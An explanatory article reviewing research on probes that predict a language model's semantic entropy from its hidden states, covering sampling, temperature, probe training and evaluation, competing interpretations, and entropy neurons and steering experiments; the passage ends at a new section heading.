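# Hidden-state probes that predict how much a language model's own answers would vary

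## What varies when a language model is sampled, and how a probe reads it

Hidden-state probes for answer variability are small classifiers that predict, from a language model's internal activations, how much its answers to a question would differ if somebody asked it many times. A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Some questions therefore get the same answer on every attempt, while others get a new answer nearly every time. This variation, called sampling variability, is useful to know because answers that change from one attempt to the next are often wrong. Measuring it directly takes five to ten times as much computation as producing a single answer, according to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024). A probe avoids most of that computation by using the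 activations from one pass through the model.

Such probes work, but it is less clear why. The activations might encode the model's own behaviour, how many answers the question actually has, or merely what type of question it is. Telling these apart requires being precise about what varies and what a probe reads.

### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

A language model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer, the design behind current language models, processes these tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads bring in information from the same position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.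 Both add their output to the vector. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. In the small model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden state has 2,048 numbers. Each position has 29 hidden states, one before the first layer and one after each of the 28 layers.

After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The sampling program draws a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y, made of n tokens, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

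p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Every possible answer has a probability, so the model, the prompt and the sampling setting together determine a probability distribution over whole answers, called the model's output distribution, p.

Randomness enters only when a token is drawn. In the experiment in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the program saves the hidden states at the last prompt token, just before generation starts. In one sense the output distribution is already settled at that point, but no single vector necessarily contains it. The last hidden state directly yields only the probabilities of the first answer token. Every later token takes another pass, in which the attention heads can again draw on all earlier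 positions. The first token may be a near-certain "The" while the substance of the answer remains open. The architecture doesn't require any one place in the model to contain an advance summary of how much its complete answers would vary, so whether such a summary exists is an empirical question.

### Temperature

Temperature is the number by which the sampling program divides the scores before applying softmax. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

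p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly across tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and "temperature 0" by convention means always choosing that token, which is called greedy sampling. The scores in the example are the same at every temperature. A prompt's hidden states don't depend on temperature either, so the same hidden state goes with many output distributions, and a statement about how variable a model's answers are means little without the sampling setting. For example, a probe whose training labels come from samples at temperature 1 predicts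 variability at that temperature.

Experimenters often exclude unlikely tokens as well. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled at temperature 1 but restricted each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and to a set of tokens covering 90 percent of the probability. They drew another answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best guess and judged correctness on that answer.

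Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round when they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to server load, because the number of requests a server processes together affects the order of the sums, and so the scores. A small shift can swap two tokens that were nearly tied. This variation comes from the system running the model and makes p harder to measure. Some commercial models also no longer let users set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of documentation for web developers, Anthropic's newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that include a temperature, while Google's Gemini ignores it. Probe experiments need access to hidden states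 anyway, so researchers run them on models with public weights, where they also control the sampling.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes, is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The entropy of a model's raw answers mixes differences in wording with differences in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy of the three strings is still 0.94, although the model now gives the same answer nine times out of ten. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers leaves 0.9 and 0.1, and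 the entropy falls to 0.33.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, is the entropy after this regrouping. Its calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Grouping the answers is the delicate step. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" is not a statement on its own and entails the full sentence only as a reply to the question about France. An algorithm takes the answers one by one, compares each with a member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa, a language model trained for the purpose, and compared its output with their own labels on 300 generated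 answers. It matched their labels on 92.7 percent of them for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and on 95.5 percent for CoQA, a collection of questions about given passages. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

Entailment in both directions is sometimes too strict a test. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model replied "in 1998" in some samples and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the algorithm formed two groups and treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the failures of their method.

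Once the groups exist, one can weight them by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers inside them, or simply count. The counting version, discrete semantic entropy, needs no access to the probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well. If N is the number of sampled answers, K the number of groups and nₖ the number of answers in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over the K groups, with pₖ = nₖ / N

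(In their account of the formula, Kossen and colleagues print K where the divisor should be N. This is a misprint, since the resulting shares would not add up to 1.)

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three terms of the sum are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning.

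Semantic entropy estimated from ten samples cannot exceed 2.30 nats, however varied the model's answers are. Ten samples can also miss rare answers. If a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, its true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, but about 35 percent of the time all ten samples will have the common meaning and the estimate will be 0.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the problem on five models and four sets of questions, treating an estimate from 100 samples as the truth. The ten-sample count was too low on average. Its mean squared error ranged from 0.09, for one model on HotpotQA, to 2.04, for another on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The larger figure corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 nats, more than half the range that ten samples can cover.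 Their remedy comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, a standard estimator of this kind puts the number of meanings at 3.3 rather than 3. Their adjusted version had the smallest error of the counting methods for every model and every set of questions, but the probe studies generally train on the plain count. Some of the labels in those studies are therefore wrong, and even a probe that tracked the output distribution perfectly would not get a perfect score against them.

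### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe is a small model that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property, while the language model that produced the states stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies that looked for grammar in the representations of language systems, for instance by predicting a word's part of speech. The simplest type is linear. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, it computes

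ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W a set of weights, b a constant, and g a function that turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property there is one weight for each number in the hidden state, and g squeezes the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians know this as logistic regression.

To build their semantic entropy probes, Kossen and colleagues had the model answer each question greedily and stored a hidden state from that answer. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the discrete semantic entropy. They labeled each entropy "high" or "low", choosing the threshold that left the values on each side closest to their own average, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the stored state. The threshold depends on the dataset, so an entropy of 0.90 may count as high in one and low in another. An accuracy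 probe differs only in its label, which is whether the model's answer was correct. That label requires reference answers, which semantic entropy doesn't need because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

Researchers also choose which layer and token position a probe reads. Kossen and colleagues tried all layers and two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the finished answer. A probe at the earlier position comes closest to a real forecast because the model has not yet written any of the answer.

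A probe has to be tested on questions it was not trained on. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses 784 questions and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each, so a linear probe on the full states would have more weights than questions and could generally fit any labels, even random ones. The paper first compresses each state to 16 numbers, then splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. A harder test uses a different dataset, where patterns specific to the training questions no longer help.

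Most studies report the results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores two high-entropy questions at 0.9 and 0.4, and three low-entropy questions at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC even if its probabilities are all far too high.

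A probe's AUROC also depends on what counts as a positive case. For a semantic entropy probe, that is normally a question with high semantic entropy, but researchers also use these probes, and semantic entropy itself, to flag wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues used sampled semantic entropy to flag wrong answers and reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. The gap is good evidence that the grouping is worth doing. The AUROC is below 1 partly because a model that repeats the same mistake every time has a semantic entropy of zero. Variability and error overlap, but an AUROC for predicting one is not comparable with an AUROC for predicting the other.

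### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe predicts semantic entropy well on new questions, the hidden states contain information about it. There is reason to expect this because, as Liang and colleagues point out, the hidden states determine the token probabilities, and these determine the distribution over meanings, given a rule for which answers mean the same. They call such a probe a "surrogate" estimator, since it reads one stage of the computation to estimate the uncertainty at another. A linear probe that predicts well also shows that the information, or something correlated with it, is available at a single place and in a simple form.

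A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe after the language model, and that this training does not take into account how the model arrives at its output. The probe finds a correlation between a vector and a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions that the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step.

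In an experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was of no use for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), they also warn that a probe only indicates that something correlated with the property is present, and cannot isolate what that something is. This limit applies directly to probes for variability. Controls help with part of the problem. Hewitt and Liang's control, which Belinkov describes, trains the same probe on randomised labels, and a probe that does nearly as well on those is memorising. But a probe can pass that control and still be reading something that is only correlated with the property.

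### Three explanations

A probe that predicts semantic entropy may be detecting the spread of the model's output distribution, p, or something correlated with it. One alternative is the spread of the world answer distribution, p*, which describes how plausible or frequent each answer actually is, regardless of what the model would produce. Another is simple features of the question. All three tend to vary together, so a good AUROC does not show which one the hidden state represents.

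On the self-directed reading, the probe decodes a representation of the model's own output distribution. Kossen and colleagues lean toward this reading when they call semantic entropy "an inherent property of the model" that its hidden states should encode. An example from Farquhar and colleagues fits it well. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D. Because the drug has only one target, the variation is a fact about the model, and a hidden state that predicts it would seem to represent something about the model too.

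The world-directed reading is that the decoded state represents the spread of plausible answers in the world. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) collected questions with more than one right answer and estimated p* for them from how often the facts occur together in text. For a question asking for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they estimated 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, an entropy of 0.63 nats. A model that matched these proportions would vary its answer between samples without ever being wrong. A probe could predict this variation from a state that represents only that two names fit the question, and nothing about what the model itself will do.

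On the question-feature explanation, a probe can predict semantic entropy without reading either distribution. BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, and when answers can have only two meanings, semantic entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Kossen and colleagues suspect that this accounts for some unusually high scores on that dataset, because for a fairly weak model such as Llama-2-7B, recognising a yes-no question is enough to predict low entropy. A probe that had learned only to recognise such questions would pass the usual test, and a probe that read only the question's words might pass it too.

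## Semantic entropy probes and the neurons found with them

Kossen and colleagues could predict semantic entropy from hidden states on all four question sets they tried, not only on BioASQ, where a detector for yes-no questions might explain a high score. The other three were TriviaQA; SQuAD, whose questions are about encyclopedia articles; and NQ Open, whose questions were typed into a search engine by people. The models were normally given only the question and had to answer from memory.

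Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini generated the short answers. Their prompt included five examples and asked for a reply "as briefly as possible", and the answers averaged about 15 characters. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B generated the long answers, which had to be one complete sentence and averaged about 100 characters.

### How the probe is built

The probe reads a hidden state stored with the greedy answer and learns to predict whether ten further samples had high or low semantic entropy. The researchers grouped the samples by meaning, using DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for long ones. Once trained, the probe needs only the greedy answer, or only the prompt if it reads the last prompt token. At the last answer token, the hidden state follows the greedy answer, but the label describes the ten other samples.

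The threshold between high and low is the value that minimises

Σ (H − mean of the low group)² + Σ (H − mean of the high group)²

where H is a question's semantic entropy and each sum covers the questions on one side of the threshold. Take five questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30. A cut between 0.90 and 1.61 gives a total of 0.65. The next best cut, between 0.33 and 0.90, gives 1.03. The first three questions therefore count as low and the other two as high.

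This label discards much of the difference between questions. In the example, a question that gets the same answer every time and one whose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 are both "low". Kossen and colleagues chose two classes partly to make comparison with accuracy probes easier. They also tried splitting the questions into equal halves, which worked slightly less well, and using labels that kept some of the gradation, which brought no improvement in early tests.

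A hidden state of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and the training sets had about 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. For their summary comparisons, the researchers joined the states of five neighbouring layers, giving 20,480 numbers for this model. The probe has far more weights than training examples, and the regression penalised large weights.

### Before the answer and after it

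Kossen and colleagues obtained AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95 for telling high entropy from low at the last answer token with short answers, depending on the model and the question set. The scores generally rose toward the later layers and were only slightly lower at the last prompt token. The lower end of this range is modest, since an AUROC of 0.7 means that three in ten pairs of one high-entropy and one low-entropy example are ranked in the wrong order.

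The scores at the last prompt token are the more interesting ones, because the model has not yet produced anything. However, a probe could score well there just by picking up how spread out the first answer token's probabilities are. The last layer's state at the end of the prompt directly determines those probabilities, and when an answer is only a word or two long, its first token often settles its meaning. The probe would then be capturing information about the model's output distribution, but only for the next token. The paper's baselines do not include the obvious comparison, the entropy of the first token, which takes almost no extra compute.

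This account works less well for long answers, which tend to begin with words that reveal little. The probes still predicted entropy for long answers at both token positions, and their scores peaked in intermediate layers more often than with short answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that states near the end of the network mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a full sentence often has more to do with syntax than with the substance of the answer. If so, the intermediate layers contain information relevant to the whole answer. That information could be a forecast of the answer's variability, but it could also be a representation of how obscure the question is.

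The first token also can't explain the scores at the last answer token, where the model is about to predict the end of the text. But a probe at that position has another advantage, because the hidden state can carry information about the answer just given. A question answered with "1847" leaves far more room for variation than one answered with "Yes".

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, give some reason to think that models settle the content of an answer early. They gave eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, to a chat model and the base model it was trained from. In all eight domains, the chat model's 50 answers concentrated on fewer topics than the base model's. When the researchers wrote the opening of the chat model's answer themselves, on a specific topic they chose, its later tokens had higher entropy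 than when the same opening followed a prompt about that topic. They conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. If so, information about how varied the topics will be could well be present at the end of the prompt.

### Yes-no questions

The AUROC for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ was very high at both token positions, even in the early layers, where the model has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's yes-no questions. Their explanation depends on the model being fairly weak.

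Suppose that 40 of 100 questions are yes-no questions, all with low entropy, and that a weak model gives varied answers to 50 of the other 60. A detector that outputs only "yes-no question" or "other question" ranks a high-entropy question above a low-entropy one in 80 percent of pairs and ties in the rest. Its AUROC is 0.90, with each tie counted as half. If a stronger model gives varied answers to only 25 of the 60, the same detector scores 0.77, because it gives the same output for those 25 as for the 35 that the model answers consistently.

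A detector with no information about the model can thus score near the top of the paper's range. Scoring yes-no questions and open questions separately would remove the effect, but the paper gives only the combined score. The other three sets have few yes-no questions, so this shortcut cannot account for the results there, though milder versions of it might. For example, a question asking for a year has many wrong answers close to the right one, each counted as a separate meaning, while a question about which of two teams won has only two likely answers.

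### Adding a passage that contains the answer

To check that the probe was not relying on such correlations, Kossen and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the question the same. TriviaQA supplies each question with a passage from which the answer is easy to find. The researchers normally left this passage out, but for this experiment they put it before the question. They then took the probe they had trained for Llama-2-7B without passages and applied it at the last answer token.

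With the passage, the model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 and its accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent. Without the passage, most of the probe's estimated probabilities of high entropy were around 0.9. With it, they shifted clearly downward, although the probe had not been trained on prompts of this kind.

The 26 percent accuracy applies only to this experiment. The paper's appendix reports 64.8 percent for the same model and dataset, also with short answers, and the paper does not explain the difference. The average entropy of 1.84 fits the lower figure better, since the maximum for ten samples is 2.30. The model's answers were evidently nearly always scattered at baseline in this experiment.

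The experiment rules out a probe that depends only on the question's wording, since the wording stayed the same. But it does little to distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict the result.

The self-directed reading gives the simplest account of why the probe's output changes when the model is given the passage. The passage narrows the model's output distribution, so a representation of that distribution should change, and the probe's output should change with it.

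On the world-directed reading, the passage changes which answers are plausible, because a model's estimate of what is true has to depend on the evidence in its prompt. Someone who reads a passage naming the winner of a race will consider fewer candidates than before, and this is a judgement about the race. A state that represents the range of plausible answers given the evidence would change in the same way as the output distribution. The passage doesn't change the facts, so a state that represented only how often each answer is true in the world should stay the same.

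The question-feature explanation can also account for the lower scores if it is extended slightly to cover features of the whole prompt. A prompt with a passage is easier, so a probe that has learned to detect difficulty would give it a lower score. The drop could even be an artifact. Nearly all outputs start around 0.9, which leaves much more room to move down than up, and an unfamiliar kind of prompt could push the hidden states away from the region where the probe predicts high entropy.

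An irrelevant passage of the same length would test this last possibility. The model's answers should still vary widely, and a probe that tracks its output distribution should still give high scores. A passage that supports two different answers equally well would also be a useful control. Neither control would distinguish the self-directed reading from the world-directed one, because the passage would affect the plausible answers and the model's actual answers in the same way.

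### Finding wrong answers

Kossen and colleagues also compared their semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes at flagging wrong answers. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the two did about equally well, even though the semantic entropy probes were trained without correct answers. Averaged over question sets, the semantic entropy probe's AUROC minus the accuracy probe's ranged from −0.020 to 0.028 across models and answer lengths.

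The difference between the two probes was larger on question sets they hadn't been trained on. For the summary figures, the researchers trained each probe on one set and tested it on the others. The semantic entropy probe was ahead by 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B, and by 7.9 and 2.2 points in the two comparisons for Llama-2-70B. The standard errors range from 0.4 to 3.5 points, so the finding that it was ahead is fairly secure, though the size of its lead is sometimes uncertain. Methods that sample ten more answers, including semantic entropy itself, still did better than either probe.

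Better transfer is evidence against the probe relying on peculiarities of one question set, but it could still rely on features that mean the same thing across sets, such as how obscure a person named in the question is. The transfer scores measure how well the probes flag wrong answers, which a probe could do on a new set without predicting semantic entropy well.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on familiar questions with four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets and read both probes at the last prompt token. These are their AUROCs for flagging wrong answers, averaged over the four models:

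| Question set | Semantic entropy from ten samples | Semantic entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Sampling again scored highest. The accuracy probe beat the semantic entropy probe on two sets and tied with it on BioASQ, a slightly less favourable result for the semantic entropy probe than the earlier one. The test sets contained only about 150 questions each, so scores for single models are uncertain by roughly 0.04, but some gaps are far larger. For Ministral on MedicalQA, sampled semantic entropy reached 0.772 and the probe only 0.539, barely better than guessing. A probe that ranked questions accurately by their entropy would have scored much closer to the sampled measure, so semantic entropy is evidently not easy to read in every model and subject.

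Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses. Many of Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions had an entropy near zero, and some of these were wrong. Phillips and colleagues call such answers confidently wrong. Their accuracy probe gave these low-entropy answers a wide range of risk scores, often higher for the wrong answers than for the right ones. The hidden states therefore contained information about error that was missing from the spread of the sampled answers. A semantic entropy probe could also use this information, which may concern the question's difficulty or obscurity, wherever it correlates with entropy.

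*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) extends the method from questions with short factual answers to programs that a model writes. It counts two programs as having the same meaning if they behave the same way, which the experimenters check by symbolic execution, analysing each program for whole classes of inputs at once. Grouping programs by behaviour avoids some of the doubtful judgements involved in deciding whether one sentence entails another. The experimenters then train probes at both token positions, as in the original work. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict a distribution over meanings before the first answer token, instead of a single high-or-low label.

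### Is entropy easier to read because it is internal?

Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy probes transfer better because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness depends on an outside standard and on labels that may be noisy. Semantic entropy should therefore be easier to predict from a hidden state than correctness. As evidence, they report that probes predict semantic entropy with a higher AUROC than accuracy probes predict accuracy in all four models that gave short answers.

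The first part of the argument is right in one sense, because the hidden states determine the model's semantic entropy at a given sampling setting. By contrast, whether an answer is correct also depends on facts that the model may not have learned, and a probe can't recover those from the hidden states. But the hidden states also determine the average length of the model's answers and the share that begin with a vowel, and nobody would infer from this that the model represents those quantities about itself.

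The comparison of AUROCs is weaker evidence than it looks. Kossen and colleagues treat AUROC as a good measure of a task's difficulty because it doesn't depend on how common each class is, but it does depend on how well separated the classes are. Their threshold splits semantic entropy values into two compact groups, while correctness is already binary, so they can't choose a similar threshold for it. For short answers, they also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, so some right answers worded unexpectedly presumably count as wrong. The entropy labels are also noisy because they are estimated from ten samples, but there is no reason to expect the two kinds of noise to be equally harmful.

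More importantly, both rival explanations predict the same difference. The form of a question limits how many answers it can have, and a probe can detect the form from the prompt, but the form is a much weaker indicator of whether the model's answer will be right. Yes-no questions are the extreme case, because they keep entropy low even though the model can still often be wrong. Entropy could therefore be easier to predict than correctness even if the hidden states contained nothing specifically about the model's own behaviour.

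In the four newer models, how readable correctness is seems to depend a good deal on the model. These results also make it hard to maintain that correctness is difficult to read because it is external. On TriviaQA with Qwen, the accuracy probe reached an AUROC of 0.888 before the model had produced any of its answer, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy from ten samples. With Llama and Ministral, semantic entropy scored higher than the probe.

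One detail from the original paper suggests that the two probes detect different things. For Llama-2-7B, semantic entropy was easiest to predict from layers 28 to 32 of 32, and accuracy from layers 18 to 22. Mistral 7B and Llama-3-70B showed a similar gap, with accuracy easiest to predict around the middle of the network or before it, and entropy at the very end. In Phi-3 Mini the order was reversed, though the layers were closer together. One would expect a signal to be clearest near the output if it concerned the model's own answers, but also if the probe picked up some by-product of the last steps of generating them. A more direct test of whether the signal is internal would be to check if another model's states on the same questions predict the entropy just as well.

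### A handful of neurons

A linear probe spreads its weights over thousands of numbers, which makes it hard to say where the information is. Han, Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, a paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, looked for a smaller set. They trained linear probes with L1 regularisation, which changes the penalty on the weights. The regression minimises

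prediction error + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight on the i-th number and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common L2 penalty, which Kossen and colleagues used, adds up wᵢ² instead. The change looks minor but has a large effect on small weights. Reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 saves 0.0001 λ under the squared penalty and 0.01 λ under the absolute one. The squared penalty therefore leaves many small weights in place, while the absolute one sets most of them to exactly zero.

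The sparse probes used very few neurons but predicted semantic entropy as well as probes that used all of them. This makes the signal easier to study, but other neurons may also carry the information. If several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest.

Han and colleagues then intervened on the selected neurons and found that this changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers. Unlike the probe results above, this shows that the neurons affect what the model produces, though they may not be where the model represents its own uncertainty.

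### Producing variability and representing it

A component produces variability if changing its activity changes how much the model's answers vary. It represents variability if its activity carries information about how much the answers vary and other parts of the model use it for that information. The difference is roughly that between an amplifier's volume knob, which sets the loudness, and a sound level meter, which registers it. A probe and an intervention would both pick out the knob, because its position predicts the loudness and turning it changes the loudness.

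Language models have components that work much like such a knob. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer's feed-forward network. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but their output has almost no direct effect on token scores. In GPT-2 Small (2019), the matrix that converts the final hidden state into scores gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the state's 768 dimensions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

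Their influence comes from a step in between. Before computing the scores, the model normalises the final hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that an entropy neuron adds a vector v to the state x. The scores ignore v itself, but v increases the standard deviation, so everything else in the state shrinks. To a good approximation,

new scores = old scores × sd(x) / sd(x + v)

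Temperature divides all the scores by the same number, so a neuron that doubles the standard deviation has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, this raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02 nats. The order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding would give the same output.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by setting neurons to their average activity, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the neuron's effect. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B.

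In one experiment, researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens so that GPT-2 could predict the second copy with great confidence. The activation of several entropy neurons changed markedly during the repetition. When the researchers kept one neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 percent, which shows that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. This reduction slightly increases the model's loss when a prediction is right, but limits the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

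Attention heads that detect repeated text drive this neuron, at least in part. When the researchers disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activity dropped close to its level on the first copy. They regard the evidence as preliminary, but it suggests that when text repeats, the attention heads detect the repetition, the neuron becomes active and the scores shrink. None of these steps requires an estimate of how varied the model's output is or will be. In this setting, the neuron's activity would help a probe predict the spread, and intervening on the neuron would change the spread, even though the neuron responds to a property of the text.

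*INTRYGUE* (2026) describes a similar intervention on the question-answering dataset CoQA. Setting the top 30 entropy neurons to their average activity consistently lowered the entropy of the generated text, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. This kind of control matters for any claim about particular neurons, because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a model makes its output incoherent, and incoherent answers differ from one another.

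The neurons that Han and colleagues selected are not necessarily entropy neurons in this sense. Entropy neurons flatten the distribution of each token, whereas semantic entropy depends on meanings, and a model can vary its wording a great deal without changing its answer. But the same doubt applies to the selected neurons, because a neuron can predict and affect semantic entropy without representing the model's own variability. For example, a neuron might be active when a name in the question is unfamiliar. Forcing it to be active would then make the model treat a familiar name as unfamiliar, and its answers would vary more. Or a neuron might be active when many answers fit the question, and changing it would change how many answers the model treats as possible.

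### Steering along a direction

Conversely, a quantity can be easy to read from hidden states even when changing it there has little effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted hidden states from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B by the entropy of the token the model was about to predict, and averaged the states in each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so entropy was easy to decode. The researchers then steered the chat model by adding a vector that moved its hidden states toward the average for high or low entropy. Across the whole range, the entropy of its output changed only marginally.

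They repeated the procedure with the model's surprise at the token it had just read, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it had given that token beforehand. This time steering worked. Moving the states toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and moving them toward low surprise reduced it. This agrees with what happened when they varied the last token of the text itself. With H for the entropy before the new token, S for the surprise at that token and ΔH for the resulting change in entropy, they found that

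ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Tokens that the model samples have an average surprise of exactly H, so the first term measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The sensitivity a was about the same in chats and in ordinary web text. The constant β was near zero for web text and strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token that was no more surprising than expected.

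These experiments concern the entropy of single tokens, so they don't directly test semantic entropy probes. Still, they show that a good probe can mislead about causes. The state that best matched the output's entropy had hardly any influence on it, while a state that concerned the input had a clear influence. The entropy curve seems to track the output's entropy more than control it. Calling the curve a representation of the model's own uncertainty would require evidence that a later step uses it, since it could also be a by-product of computing the prediction. A failure to steer is also never quite conclusive, because a different layer or a stronger intervention might have worked.

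In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) derived directions for uncertainty from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, without training a probe or drawing any samples. For each word, they calculated which direction in the hidden state at a given layer makes the model more likely to produce that word later on, using an average of how small changes at that layer affect the final one. They then subtracted the average direction for the certainty words from that for the doubt words to get an axis of uncertainty. They built four such axes, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and uncertainty in general.

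Steering along these axes made models' answers more hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. Braun and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the axes capture representations that shape behaviour. That seems fair, but the result is not very surprising, because the axes come from words of doubt. Braun and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty a model can put into words from the uncertainty in its output probabilities, and they multiply a measure of each to get their final score. Sampling variability reflects the second kind. For example, a model that replied "I'm not sure" in all ten samples would express doubt every time but have a semantic entropy of zero.

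## Probes that recover the whole answer distribution

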